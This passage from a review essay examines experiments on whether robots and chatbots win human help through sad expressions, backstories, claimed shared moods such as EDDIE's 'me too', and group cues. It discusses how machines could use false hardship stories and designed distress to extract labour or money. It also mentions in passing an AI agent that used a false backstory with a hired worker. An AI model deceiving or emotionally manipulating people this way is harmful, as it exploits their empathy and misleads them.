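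But people also found the sad robot warmer and more likeable than the one that spoke, and felt less discomfort with it. Sixteen participants complained that the spoken request was rude. Lost trust matters little when a robot needs one push from a stranger, but it would matter if the robot later needed the same person to follow its directions or believe what it said.

### From not hurting a machine to working for it

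These experiments give stronger evidence that a machine's distress can stop people from harming it than that it can make people work for it. Only Wieringa's boring task measured work in the ordinary sense. The virtual pushes briefly imitated work, and leaving NAO switched on required none.

People may see avoiding harm to a robot and helping it as separate matters. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that cruelty to a robot is real cruelty, but said he did not have the same intuition about kindness to one. If most people judged this way, they could feel obliged to leave a robot alone without seeing anything admirable in helping it. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested this idea and did not confirm it. That removes one reason to expect people to avoid harming robots but not help them. However, the research measured how people judge the treatment of robots,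 and people who admire kindness to a robot may still not help one.

Research on cooperation gives more reason for doubt. *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior* (de Kleijn, van Es and colleagues, 2019) found that attributing human traits to artificial agents did not make people more altruistic towards them. In *A psychology and game theory approach to human–robot cooperation* (Hsieh, 2022), people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with Cozmo, a small robot with an expressive face. Those who correctly recognised its sad and angry expressions cooperated less. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up chance patterns, and it concerns anger as well as sadness, but it does show that recognising a robot's distress need not lead to generosity.

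A machine can combine the two kinds of behaviour by making a person responsible for its apparent suffering. Participants had to either shake the robot themselves, which seemed to hurt it, or do the boring task. A company could create the same kind of choice with a virtual pet that appears to starve unless its owner pays for food, an example Wieringa gives in calling for regulation. The owner would feel cruel for not paying, even though the company designed the pet to seem hungry.

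A stuck delivery robot has much less of this power, because passers-by did nothing to cause its trouble and someone else may come along. It could give people a reason to care by explaining how it got stuck, but it would then be relying on a story as well as a sad face.

### Whether people get used to it

None of these experiments shows whether a distress signal still works after days or weeks. Each participant who heard NAO's plea heard it once. Horstmann and colleagues suggest studying what happens when people switch off a robot after every conversation. Wieringa's participants were reluctant to shake a distressed robot a second time, but their reaction to a second shake in the same experiment is little evidence of how they would react after dozens.

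Hsieh found that people were most willing to cooperate with Cozmo at the start of the games and gradually became less willing over the rounds. This is the closest evidence on the effect of repetition, but people may have been learning how to play or getting bored, so the decline does not show that Cozmo's expressions lost their effect.

In the virtual reality experiment, four of the 24 participants said they might stop helping the robot that spoke if they met it often in daily life. Four others said they would help the playful robot again, though one expected its novelty to fade. They made these predictions after a single session of about an hour, only part of it in virtual reality, and none of the predictions was about the sad face.

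How quickly the effect fades probably depends on what causes it. If people hesitate because a plea surprises them, as the long pauses after a functional conversation suggest, the second plea should be weaker. Doubt about whether the robot suffers might last longer, but experience can reduce it. An owner who switches NAO off every night, even though it says it is afraid of the dark, will find that it works normally every morning. An unpleasant noise could stay effective for as long as it was unpleasant, although the owner might turn down the volume.

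Habituation is less of a problem for a machine that approaches strangers, because each of them hears its plea for the first time. That advantage would shrink if many machines pleaded in the same way, since people could get used to the plea before meeting a particular robot.

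## Backstory: who the machine says it is and why it needs help

A delivery robot stuck at a kerb could tell passers-by that its name is Frank, that it has worked on this street since spring, and that a car damaged its wheel last week. None of this has to be true, and a machine can easily repeat it to everyone it meets. A plea without a story, like NAO's, gives people only the present situation to react to.

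### The parts of a backstory

A backstory can include a name, a history, a hardship that excuses failure, and a feeling about that hardship. A name distinguishes one machine from others of the same model. This may matter for reciprocity, because Fogg and Nass's participants repaid the particular computer that had helped them. A name like "Jamie" can also suggest a person, whereas "AI-Bot-002" sounds like a piece of equipment.

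Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, reason that a backstory in which a robot has changed through experience may make it seem more like a living thing, because living things change over their lives. If people empathise more with things that resemble themselves, such a backstory should increase their empathy for the robot.

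A story of hardship explains why the machine is failing. People are usually more willing to help someone who isn't to blame for their trouble, and a chatbot that attributes its errors to dust shifts the blame to whoever should have cleaned the room. A story of hardship can also make a strange request seem reasonable. An AI agent once used a false backstory this way with a hired worker.

Finally, the machine can describe the hardship neutrally or say that the hardship makes it sad. A neutral description may be enough to produce cognitive empathy, while expressed sadness could also produce affective empathy.

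### Names and histories

Darling and colleagues asked 101 people to use a mallet to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks and moves like an insect. Participants first watched the robot, and some then read a short text about it. In one version, the robot was called Frank and was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. In the other, it was called "this object" and was given no personality, but it had been around the laboratory for a few months, had got out of the building the week before, and had behaved oddly ever since. The experimenter then handed each participant a mallet and told them to strike "Frank" or "the object".

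People who had read about Frank waited 5.4 seconds on average, people who had read about the object's experiences waited 6.1 seconds, and people who had read nothing waited 3.5 seconds. Waiting times did not differ detectably between the two stories, so a name and a favourite colour may add little to a plain history. But each story had only about 34 readers, too few to reveal a small difference. The evidence that either story made people hesitate longer is also fairly weak in the overall comparison, because each story's effect only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a one-sided test for longer hesitation.

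The effect was much clearer when the robot stayed still. People then waited 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 seconds without one. When the robot moved, they waited 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that the stories may have raised expectations that the toy's simple movements did not meet. They also mention that some participants disliked insects. If unmet expectations are the reason, a rich backstory would work best for a machine that people cannot watch for long.

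Hesitating for a few seconds before hitting a robot is very different from helping it. The delay may also have come partly from confusion. Someone who has just read that Frank is friendly and played with other bugs last week has more to make sense of when told to hit him than someone who has read nothing. Horstmann and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting the long pauses before people switched NAO off.

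Whether the machine tells the story about itself also matters. In *Socially Assistive Robots as Storytellers that Elicit Empathy*, Spitale, Okamoto and colleagues (2022) had a small humanoid robot tell three stories to each of 46 students. It introduced itself to all of them as Botty, a companion robot that could not move its feet. In one story, a robot lives on a lonely man's bedside table and longs to see the world. It tries to escape by swinging from a lamp chain, but hits a wall and breaks into three pieces. The man spends the evening repairing it. Half the students heard this as Botty's own story, and the other half heard it about a robot called Danny.

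Students answered eight questions about their empathy after each story, for a maximum score of 40. The bedside story scored 25.3 when Botty told it about itself and 22.0 when it was about Danny. Scores were also higher for first-person telling when all three stories were combined, but only the bedside story showed a clear difference on its own. A story about a child with autism scored about the same whether or not Botty had a part in it (26.2 against 25.3).

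It is less clear whether people feel as much for a robot as for a human character. Spitale and colleagues say in their abstract that the robot drew more empathy when the character was also a robot. However, they found no detectable difference between the three stories, and the one about the child had the highest average in both versions. The students who later heard about Danny had given 28.0 to a recorded story about a boy with a leg brace who wants to buy a lame puppy. The comparison is loose because they always heard that story first and through headphones, but it gives no reason to think that robots are especially good subjects for sad stories.

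The experiment is evidence that a machine can gain empathy by telling its backstory in the first person. Nobody asked the students to do anything for Botty, so the experiment did not test whether that empathy would lead to help.

### A hardship that gets worse

In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) recruited 220 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each saw a picture of Kuri, a small home robot, with captions in which it described trying to shop for groceries as its vision gradually failed. At each of 24 steps, the participant answered yes or no to a request for help. The robot described its problems sadly, humorously or in neutral status messages.

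People who read the sad version went longer before first refusing than people who read the neutral one. The funny version made no detectable difference. The odds of helping at every step were 3.3 times as high in the sad group as in the neutral group. Frederiksen and colleagues describe this as a probability 3.3 times as high, but their method (logistic regression) compares odds. If 20% of the neutral group had helped throughout, the result would imply 45% in the sad group, not 66%.

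The sad story delayed people's first refusal but did not increase the total number of times they agreed to help. After refusing, people in all three groups typically said yes again within two or three steps. The delay could still be useful to a robot in a shop, because a real customer who refuses once will probably walk away. A machine that can keep asking, such as by phone message, would gain less from a sad story, since people in this experiment often gave in to repeated requests anyway.

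Agreeing to help took one click and didn't commit anyone to any work. An earlier pilot with 308 people was slightly more demanding, because a refusal ended the study and each yes meant staying for another step. At the fifth step, 69 of the 103 people who read the sad version remained, compared with 56 of 103 for the funny version and 40 of 102 for the neutral one. The sad version therefore kept about 280 more people per 1,000 than the neutral one, roughly the same gain as NAO got by begging. But the pilot also asked people after every step whether they felt sorry for the robot, which may have suggested that they should. Some may also have stayed out of curiosity about what would happen next.

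People who were more familiar with robots agreed to help more often, by about 1.3 more times out of 24 for each extra point on a five-point familiarity scale. If people helped machines because machines are new to them, familiarity should have made them less helpful. However, participants rated their own familiarity, and those who rated it higher also agreed more with statements such as "I felt for the robot". A tendency to say yes to any question could also produce this pattern.

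### Jamie, AI-Bot-002 and the dusty workplace

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested the effects of a name and a feeling separately. They paid 244 people recruited online £3 each for a session of about 20 minutes. Each participant labelled 20 pictures with a chatbot, deciding, for example, whether an animal was a cat or an owl. The chatbot suggested a label, the participant chose one, and the pair succeeded only if both were right. The chatbot was right about the first 12 pictures and wrong about the last eight.

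The chatbot then apologised for its mistakes, which the researchers had planned. Over four rounds of conversation, it blamed the mistakes on poor cooling, dust and long working hours, and promised to do better. In one version it asked the participant to imagine a "workspace being filled with dust". The researchers chose these problems because they can cause real computer failures and because people know similar hardships from their own jobs.

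The experiment varied three features of the chatbot, with two versions of each, and tested all eight combinations. The chatbot was either "Jamie", with a cartoon outline of a person seen from behind, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It either expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness or described its problems matter-of-factly, and it either used emojis or didn't. Each combination had 30 or 31 participants. Most of the chatbot's lines were fixed in advance, but the language model GPT-4 wrote the greeting and the first reply to each message.

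The researchers had told all participants that they would be talking to an AI, so sympathy for Jamie, the chatbot, didn't depend on mistaking it for a person. One participant who comforted it wrote, "I know it can't really feel emotions." But no group believed Jamie was human, so the experiment cannot show how much the disclosure reduced sympathy.

Participants then rated their agreement with one statement, that they were willing to help the chatbot when it had trouble, for example by correcting a wrong label. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.76 when the chatbot was matter-of-fact and 4.11 when it expressed emotion (p = .037). Neither the human name and picture (p = .158) nor emojis (p = .441) had a detectable direct effect on this rating.

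Emotional expression raised people's stated willingness to help by about a third of a standard deviation. It accounted for 1.6% of the variation in their answers, while their general attitude towards AI accounted for 7.7%. The matter-of-fact chatbot's average score was close to 4, which meant agreement, so most people were willing to say they would help even without the emotion.

Most of the gain came from people who talked to Jamie. The table combines the versions with and without emojis, using the averages Li and colleagues report for each group.

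| Identity | Matter-of-fact | Emotional | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Bot-002 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 0.10 |
| Jamie | 3.75 | 4.36 | 0.61 |

A name alone made no difference here, and emotion from "AI-Bot-002" made very little. Perhaps people find sadness more convincing from something that seems like a person. The combined effect of name and emotion was not statistically significant (p = .089), so a larger experiment would need to test it.

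Every participant heard about the heat, dust and long hours, so the experiment cannot show what effect the excuse had. That would have required a comparison with a chatbot that made the same mistakes and gave no reason. The shopping robot study has the same limitation, because the robot's vision failed in all three versions. Some people did accept the chatbot's excuse, though. One participant felt "annoyance toward whoever was not cleaning the workspace", which shows how a hardship story can move blame away from a machine.

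The excuse also didn't match the help people could give, since correcting a label doesn't clear dust from a computer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blaming hardware may have limited people's opportunities to help, and suggest that a chatbot could instead blame poor training data, which users could improve. They also recommend measuring whether people actually correct the chatbot's errors.

The researchers did measure one behaviour, which was how much people comforted the chatbot. They scored all 976 of the participants' messages from 1 to 9, where scores up to 3 meant the message ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings. The typical score, converted back from the logarithms used in the analysis, was about 2.2 for the matter-of-fact chatbot and 3.0 for the emotional one. It was 4.4 for an emotional chatbot named Jamie that used emojis, and 1.7 for a matter-of-fact one named AI-Bot-002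 that didn't. Even the most humanlike version tended to get only mild sympathy, such as being told not to worry.

Emojis increased comforting about as much as emotional language did, but had no detectable effect on empathy or willingness to help. People may answer a sad emoji with a kind phrase out of habit, and typing one takes only a few seconds. Comforting would therefore be a poor sign that people will give labour or money.

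### Whether empathy explains the help

Li and colleagues conclude that emotional expression and the human identity increased willingness to help by increasing empathy. In statistical terms, empathy was a mediator, meaning a variable that carries the effect of one thing to another. A mediation analysis first estimates how much a feature of the chatbot changes empathy. It then estimates how much willingness to help rises with empathy among people who saw the same feature. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

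indirect effect = effect of the feature on empathy × effect of empathy on willingness

total effect = direct effect + all indirect effects

For emotional expression, the indirect effect was 0.26 through affective empathy and 0.13 through cognitive empathy. The remaining direct effect was −0.06, which could easily be zero. The three figures add up to 0.33, close to the 0.35-point difference in the ratings, so empathy could account for the whole difference.

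The human identity had an indirect effect on willingness of 0.12 through affective empathy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.23. Its indirect effect through cognitive empathy and its direct effect were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The indirect effect was detectable because the name changed empathy fairly reliably and empathy was closely related to willingness, but the name's overall effect on willingness was too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

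The analysis doesn't prove that empathy caused the willingness. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sad or matter-of-fact chatbot, but they could not randomly assign how much empathy people felt. People reported their empathy and willingness in the same questionnaire after the conversation, and a generous person may score high on both. One of the three statements used to measure cognitive empathy was that the chatbot's poor performance came from its working conditions, which a person can believe without empathising. A better test would change empathy directly, for instance by asking some participants to imagine the chatbot's situation and others to concentrate on the facts.

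Darling and colleagues used a personality questionnaire to measure participants' empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. People who scored high waited 6.4 seconds before striking the robot, compared with 3.6 seconds for people who scored low. When the robot was motionless, higher empathic concern went with longer hesitation among people who had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not among those who hadn't (−0.12). The story seems to have evoked compassion in people inclined to feel it. Compassion should have mattered less if they had only been afraid of breaking an expensive toy.

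The shopping robot complicates this account. In the pilot, 95% of people who felt sorry for it agreed to help, and 87% of those who helped said they felt sorry. Frederiksen and colleagues therefore used willingness to help as their measure of empathy in the main study. But the sad, funny and neutral groups did not differ on an empathy questionnaire given at the end. Either the sad story delayed refusals for some other reason, or participants' empathy had faded by the twenty-fourth step, before they answered the questionnaire.

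In Munich, where people did real work for EDDIE, empathy had no detectable effect on how many pictures they labelled. The evidence that empathy matters is therefore stronger for how willing people say they are to help, and for whether they hesitate, than for how much work they do. Someone can feel sorry for a machine, say they would help it, and still stop after five pictures because the task is boring.

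### Why sadness can bring help without trust

*Exploring the Effects of Self-Disclosed Backstory of Social Robots* (2023) compared participants' ratings of their trust in a robot that told a happy backstory, a sorrowful one or none. Compared with no story, the happy story increased general trust and affective trust (trust based on an emotional bond), but the sorrowful story did not increase trust. The happy story also led to higher ratings of general, affective and cognitive trust than the sorrowful one. Anzabi (2024) reports the same results in *Trust in Robots*, a doctoral thesis at the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

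This is compatible with the experiments in which sadness made people more willing to help, because helping a machine and trusting it are different responses. People help when they think something needs help, and sadness is a sign of need. They trust something when they expect it to do well or to treat them well in future. A sad history is no evidence of either, and may even suggest that the machine is fragile. A person might lend ten euros to a friend who has just lost a job but hesitate to let that friend manage their savings. The sad-faced delivery robot fits this explanation, since people were more willing to push it but also saw it as less competent.

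In another experiment in Anzabi's thesis, the robot NAO talked with participants about Covid-19 and was either caring or uncaring, and either well or poorly informed. Participants had more affective trust in a caring robot that knew little than in a knowledgeable robot that didn't care. A sorrowful story may lack this kind of care for the listener, because it directs attention to the robot's own needs. Anzabi did not test whether this explains the backstory results.

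Besides trust, the studies differ in the machine's situation. The sorrowful robot told people about its past experiences, while the shopping robot had a problem that got worse as people read, and they could offer to solve it. The chatbot had just failed at a task it was doing with them. A past misfortune may make people less willing to help than a present one, even if both are equally sad. An experiment could rule out these differences by giving everyone the same story and asking some participants to trust the robot and others to help it.

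Botty's story suggests that a robot can describe a hardship and still be trusted. Students who heard it in the first person gave the robot an average trust rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for those who heard about Danny. This difference is uncertain because it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The story also wasn't purely sad, since Botty was repaired after its accident and a friend promised to take it outside. A hardship that the machine has overcome might arouse sympathy without making the machine seem unreliable.

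The best story therefore depends on the request. A sad story suits a small request for help that doesn't require the person to rely on the machine afterwards. It is less suited to getting someone to follow advice, hand over a password or invest money. A chatbot that says heat and dust have ruined its work may persuade a user to correct a few labels, but the user then has good reason to check the rest of its answers.

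## Claimed similarity: a robot that says "me too"

Besides telling a backstory about itself, a machine can claim to have something in common with the listener. Such a claim takes only a few words, and among people, even a meaningless coincidence can make a request more likely to succeed.

### Birthdays, names and fingerprints

In *What a Coincidence!* (2004), Burger, Messian and colleagues led undergraduates to believe that they shared a birthday, a first name or a type of fingerprint with a stranger. These students were more likely to comply with the stranger's request than students who knew of no match. Psychologists call such a match incidental similarity because the shared feature has nothing to do with the request.

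Burger and colleagues attribute the effect to mental shortcuts. People rarely think hard about a small request, and even a slight link to the requester gives them a good feeling, much as a friend would. The effect seems stronger when the match is surprising. In the fingerprint experiment, students complied more when they believed the shared type was rare than when they believed it was common.

Software could easily use claimed similarity, for example by introducing itself as Martin to everyone called Martin. The Munich researchers who worked with the robotic head EDDIE chose a shared mood, which is even easier to claim.

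### Why similarity might matter when people can leave

Kühnlenz and colleagues based their experiment on research into why people help strangers in distress, including work by Krebs (1975) and by Batson and colleagues (1981). According to the theory, people who empathise with someone in trouble will help in order to relieve their own discomfort if leaving is difficult. If leaving is easy, they can relieve it by leaving, so empathy alone produces little help. But if they feel they have something in common with the person, they instead want that person to be better off, which they cannot achieve by leaving.

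For situations with easy escape, the theory makes these predictions:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| With similarity | Little help | Much help |
| Without similarity | Little help | Little help |

One of Batson's experiments used similarity to produce empathy, though the table lists the two separately. Participants watched a young woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. To make some of them feel more empathy for her, the researchers told them that her values and interests were like their own. These participants were willing to take her place even when they could easily leave.

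If similarity works in that way, "me too" should make people feel more empathy for EDDIE. But if the table is right, people could feel equally sorry for every robot and still help only the one that seemed similar. The empathy scores from Munich are relevant to this question.

### Four versions of EDDIE

The 84 visitors were 18 to 52 years old, with an average age of about 25. Before meeting the robot, they rated their current mood on a picture scale. EDDIE then asked 63 of them how they were. It answered "Me too" to 43 of them and "Ok" to the other 20. With the remaining 21, it started the game without small talk.

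With half the visitors, EDDIE also matched its expression to their mood. The picture scale had five steps each for pleasure, arousal and dominance (a feeling of being in control). For every step a visitor was away from the middle, the robot's own starting value moved 25 points in the same direction, on a scale from −100 to 100. A visitor who chose the happiest picture therefore met a robot whose pleasure started at 50. These values controlled its face and its voice:

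voice feature = neutral value × (1 + a × pleasure + b × arousal + c × dominance)

The formula uses mood values between −1 and 1, and each voice feature has its own weights. For pitch, pleasure has a weight of 0.27, so a starting pleasure of 0.5 raises the pitch by 13.5%. Visitors may have noticed that the robot sounded cheerful, but they had little reason to connect this with their own questionnaire answers.

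The game was Akinator, a web game in which the player thinks of a character and the computer asks questions until it can guess who. In all four groups, EDDIE looked more confident as it got closer to an answer and discouraged when it was stuck. It guessed 71 of the 84 characters, and whether it guessed correctly had no detectable effect on how much people helped.

EDDIE then told every visitor that they had been a very good gaming partner and had finished faster than expected. The researchers included this praise because earlier work had shown that compliments make people easier to persuade. All four averages come from people the robot had just flattered. The robot then asked the visitors for help with the pictures and said they could stop at any time after the first five. From the 39th picture on, some were repeats.

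| EDDIE's reply to the visitor's mood | Expression matched | People | Average pictures labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too" | Yes | 21 | 53.28 |
| "Me too" | No | 22 | 48.64 |
| No small talk | Yes | 21 | 34.62 |
| "Ok" | No | 20 | 32.35 |

The stated similarity had a statistically significant effect (F = 6.150, p = .015; F compares variation between groups with variation within them). The matched expression had no detectable effect, and there was no sign that the two methods strengthened each other.

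People who heard the robot say "me too" labelled about 17 more pictures on average than people who didn't, an increase of roughly 50%. At that rate, saying it to 1,000 visitors would produce about 17,000 extra labels, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3,000 to 31,000.

The robot's words seem to have affected whether people started. Six people labelled nothing in the "ok" group and six in the group without small talk, compared with about two in each "me too" group. On those rough figures, "me too" would get around 200 more people per 1,000 to help. More of the people who heard "me too" also carried on to the end of the list, with 15 of 43 labelling over 70 pictures, compared with nine of the other 41.

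### How large the effect was

The paper gives standard deviations between 6.36 and 6.78 for the four groups, which cannot be right. In the "ok" group, the average was 32.35 pictures, but six people labelled none and four labelled more than 70. Those ten results alone make the standard deviation at least 25.

The printed values are almost certainly standard errors, which measure how uncertain an average is and not how widely individuals differ. The t-test between the "ok" group and the group with both kinds of adaptation confirms this. It divides the difference between the two averages by the standard error of that difference:

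t = (53.28 − 32.35) / √(6.36² + 6.72²) = 2.26

The published value is 2.167, which is close. If 6.36 and 6.72 were standard deviations, t would be about 10.

A standard error multiplied by the square root of the group size gives the standard deviation, which comes to about 30 pictures in every group. The size of the effect in standard deviations also follows directly from the published t value:

d = 2.167 × √(1/21 + 1/20) = 0.68

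This estimate was calculated here because Kühnlenz and colleagues do not give one. The estimated effect is fairly large, but with only 41 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.3. Taking the printed standard deviations at face value would give 3.2, nearly five times as much. The same kind of calculation from the F value gives about 0.54 for "me too" on its own, with or without the matched expression.

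### Problems with the comparison

Only one pair of groups differed solely in the robot's reply. People who heard "me too" without a matched expression labelled 16.3 more pictures than people who heard "ok". This difference could be due to chance (p = .086), with a 95% confidence interval from about two fewer pictures to 35 more.

The stronger result (p = .015) also depends on the group that had no small talk, so it compares "me too" with a mixture of a curt "ok" and no question at all. "Ok" may have put people off, which would make "me too" look more effective than it was. The averages show little sign of this, because people who heard "ok" helped about as much as people EDDIE had not asked. But the robot matched its expression to the mood of the people it had not asked, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "ok" either.

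The timing of the groups is another weakness. Barbara Kühnlenz first published on the experiment under her birth name, Gonsior. *An Emotional Adaption Approach to increase Helpfulness towards a Robot*, published by Gonsior, Sosnowski and colleagues in 2012, reported exactly the same averages for 41 people, who made up the "ok" group and the group with both kinds of adaptation. The researchers apparently added the other two groups later. If so, the comparison between "me too" alone and "ok" is between later and earlier visitors, and chance differences in who came could have affected it.

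"Me too" came out ahead both times, by 21 pictures between the two original groups and by 14 between the two later ones, which is somewhat reassuring. Taken alone, the later gap could be chance, and the two later groups also differed in their small talk and in the robot's expression.

Kühnlenz and colleagues also repeated the comparison without two people from the group that had no small talk. Both had trouble understanding the robot, scored high on general empathy and helped a great deal. Without them, that group labelled significantly fewer pictures than the group with both kinds of adaptation (p = .038, compared with .063 when they were included). Removing the most helpful people from a group tends to have this result. It is also hard to attribute their help to high empathy, because empathy did not predict labelling overall.

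The result for the matched expression is also uncertain. It was associated with about three more pictures on average, but the data are compatible with anything from 10 fewer to 16 more. The researchers also didn't check whether visitors noticed that the robot's mood resembled their own. In an earlier test of the expressions, 20 university staff recognised joy 85% of the time when they could both see and hear it. That shows people could usually tell when EDDIE was happy, but not whether they felt it shared their happiness.

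### Whether people felt similar to the robot

None of the questionnaires included a question about whether visitors felt they had anything in common with EDDIE. Kühnlenz and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot confirm similarity as the cause.

Saying "me too" doesn't seem to have increased helping by making people feel more empathy for the robot. On a scale from 1 to 5, average empathy towards it was 3.94 in the group that helped most and 4.13 in the group that helped least, and the groups did not differ detectably. However, the empathy measure was loose. Two of its four statements were about how people would feel if EDDIE guessed or failed to guess their character, and another was about being proud to have beaten it. People also answered after they had finished or refused the labelling, which may have changed how they felt.

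The theory requires equal empathy for a fair test of similarity. But the experiment covered only the high-empathy column of the table, so it could not show that "me too" works only on people who feel empathy for the robot. It also had no group that found it hard to leave, so it could not show that similarity matters more when leaving is easy.

Another explanation is that "me too" was the better reply. Of the 21 people in the group with both kinds of adaptation, 17 told EDDIE they were fine and asked how it was, or said something close to that. "Me too" roughly answers that question. "Ok" could pass for an answer, but it could also sound as if the robot had ignored them. Kühnlenz and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the exchange as an early success in communication that gives both sides common ground.

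The ratings fit this explanation. On five-point scales, people who heard "me too" without a matched expression rated EDDIE as more humanlike (3.07 against 2.36) and more lively (3.76 against 3.18) than people who heard "ok". They did not like it noticeably more (3.93 against 3.83), whereas Burger and colleagues think good feelings towards the requester play a part in the birthday experiments. However, people who rated EDDIE as more humanlike or lively did not label more pictures, so these ratings do not explain the help either.

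EDDIE may also have seemed more cheerful. In the two "me too" groups, 36 of the 43 people said they were in a good mood, so the robot usually said it was too. To separate the effect of agreement from that of cheerfulness, an experiment would need a robot that tells some happy visitors it is in a bad mood. The experiment would also need more unhappy visitors, since only three of the 43 reported a bad mood.

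A shared mood is a weak kind of similarity. "Fine" is the usual answer to "How are you?", so a match is unsurprising, unlike sharing a rare fingerprint. The mood may also pass within an hour. It doesn't indicate where the robot comes from or whose side the robot is on, as a claim to share the visitor's nationality or team would. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about shared background, even if "me too" did increase help.

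### Asking for directions in Munich

Kühnlenz's doctoral dissertation, *Alignment Strategies for Information Retrieval in Prosocial Human-Robot Interaction* (2013), describes how the method worked in the street. In October 2012 a wheeled robot called IURO drove around the centre of Munich and approached about 100 people. It used software to estimate each person's mood from their face, told them the estimate, and asked whether it was right. If the estimate was wrong or the software could not make one, the robot asked the person how they felt. It then said that it felt the same way and asked for directions to a public place.

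In 36 cases this led to a full conversation about the route. The other conversations may have ended because people walked away or the robot failed to understand them. The trial had no robot that asked for directions without claiming to share a mood, so it cannot show whether the claim made people more willing to help.

Thirty of the people who completed the conversation filled in a questionnaire, and their average score for willingness to help was 4.09 out of 5. This is weak evidence about passers-by in general, because it leaves out everyone who left before the end. People who reported more empathy for the robot also reported more willingness to help it. This differs from the laboratory result, but in the street both measures were questionnaire answers.

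Willingness was lower when the robot had misread a person's mood and then could not understand their speech, so that they had to press buttons. Kühnlenz concludes that reading the mood correctly can make up for poor speech recognition, and vice versa. But IURO misread the mood of only four people, and the conclusion depends on the ones whose speech it also failed to understand. People plausibly lose patience with a robot that gets both wrong, whatever they think of its claim to share their mood.

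### Prior experience with robots

The effect may differ from person to person. In *Effect of Explicit Emotional Adaptation on Prosocial Behavior of Humans towards Robots*, Kühnlenz, Kühnlenz and colleagues (2018) reported that it depends on people's prior experience with robots. The researchers use "explicit emotional adaptation" to mean a statement such as "me too".

This raises another doubt about the earlier experiment. The researchers checked that the four groups were similar in stress, general empathy and knowledge of Akinator, but the questionnaires they describe did not cover experience with robots. Each group had only about 20 people, so a few visitors with more robot experience could have shifted their group's average.

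Saying "me too" should become less effective as robots become common if it mainly affects newcomers, and more effective if it mainly affects people who know robots well. The shopping robot with failing eyesight got more offers of help from people familiar with robots. This slightly supports the second possibility, though the robot did not claim any similarity to them.

### Sharing a situation

A robot can also point to something it and a person actually share, such as the room they are in or the conversation they have just had. *In the same boat* tested this with 80 participants who received advice from a robot. The robot followed their faces and gave feedback as they acted, which suggested that it was watching what they did. It also commented on their surroundings, gestured towards them and referred to earlier parts of the conversation.

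These cues made people more likely to follow the robot's suggestions. The spoken references and gestures had the clearest effect. In Munich, too, an explicit statement worked better than a subtle adjustment of the face and voice. Perhaps people have to notice a similarity before it can affect them, and a remark is easier to notice than a slightly happier tone.

The two kinds of claim give people different information, however. Nobody can check whether EDDIE is in a good mood, but a robot that mentions the object in front of a participant, or something the participant said earlier, shows that it can perceive and remember. People then have good reason to take its advice more seriously, whether or not they feel closer to it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that shared context makes a robot persuasive than evidence that it creates a bond.

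It also measured a different kind of compliance. People who follow advice expect to benefit from it, but EDDIE's visitors gained nothing from repeatedly typing "window". Remembering what someone said may make a robot seem like a better adviser, but not more deserving of that person's time.

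## Shared nationality, team or group

A machine can claim to share a person's nationality or team almost as easily as it can claim to share their mood. A robot may need only a German first name or a coloured armband to do so.

Psychologists use the term social categorisation for the way people sort others into groups by cues such as gender, age and ethnicity. People tend to favour members of their own group, but it is hard to study why in real groups, because these have a history. A German who prefers Germans to Turks may be prejudiced, expect fairer treatment from Germans, or know more of them. Researchers avoid this problem by sorting people according to something trivial, a technique called the minimal-group method that Henri Tajfel and colleagues described in 1971. Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, mention experiments that used shirt colour, the shape of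 a token and ratings of paintings. People still favoured their own group, so membership alone seems to be enough to produce favouritism.

### From a label to a favour

For a machine to get help in this way, people have to notice the cue, count the machine as one of their own, judge it more warmly, and therefore do more for it. Most experiments measure only how warmly people judge it.

An effect on people's judgement of a robot can lead to only a very small effect on their behaviour. Suppose that a German name raises people's liking for a robot by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of liking raises the help they give by 0.2 standard deviations. The name would then raise help by only 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

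These figures are invented and may overstate the effect. In the Christchurch study, people liked the generous robot slightly more but helped it less. But a group cue might affect how much people help without making them like the machine more.

People may also not accept a machine as a member of their group. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) found that adding a robot to a team may weaken people's identification with the team, depending partly on their personality and their attitude towards robots. The robot would then be claiming membership of a team that matters less to them because the robot joined it.

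### Armin and Arman

In *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt showed 78 German students the same pictures of a robot. Half the students read that it was called Armin and came from Germany, and the other half that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university.

*Robot prejudice* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the students who evaluated Armin rated it as warmer, better designed and having more of a mind. They also felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. Willingness to live with a robot is the closest of these measures to behaviour, but the students did not have to act on it.

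Jarrett regrets that the researchers didn't measure prejudice against Turkish people, since unprejudiced students might not have preferred Armin. The students may also have expected better engineering from Germany. *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* starts from the idea that people transfer beliefs about a nation's warmth and competence to the robots it makes. Testing Turkish students could help separate this explanation from shared nationality. If they preferred Arman, shared nationality would be the likely reason, but if they too preferred Armin, Germany's reputation would be more likely.

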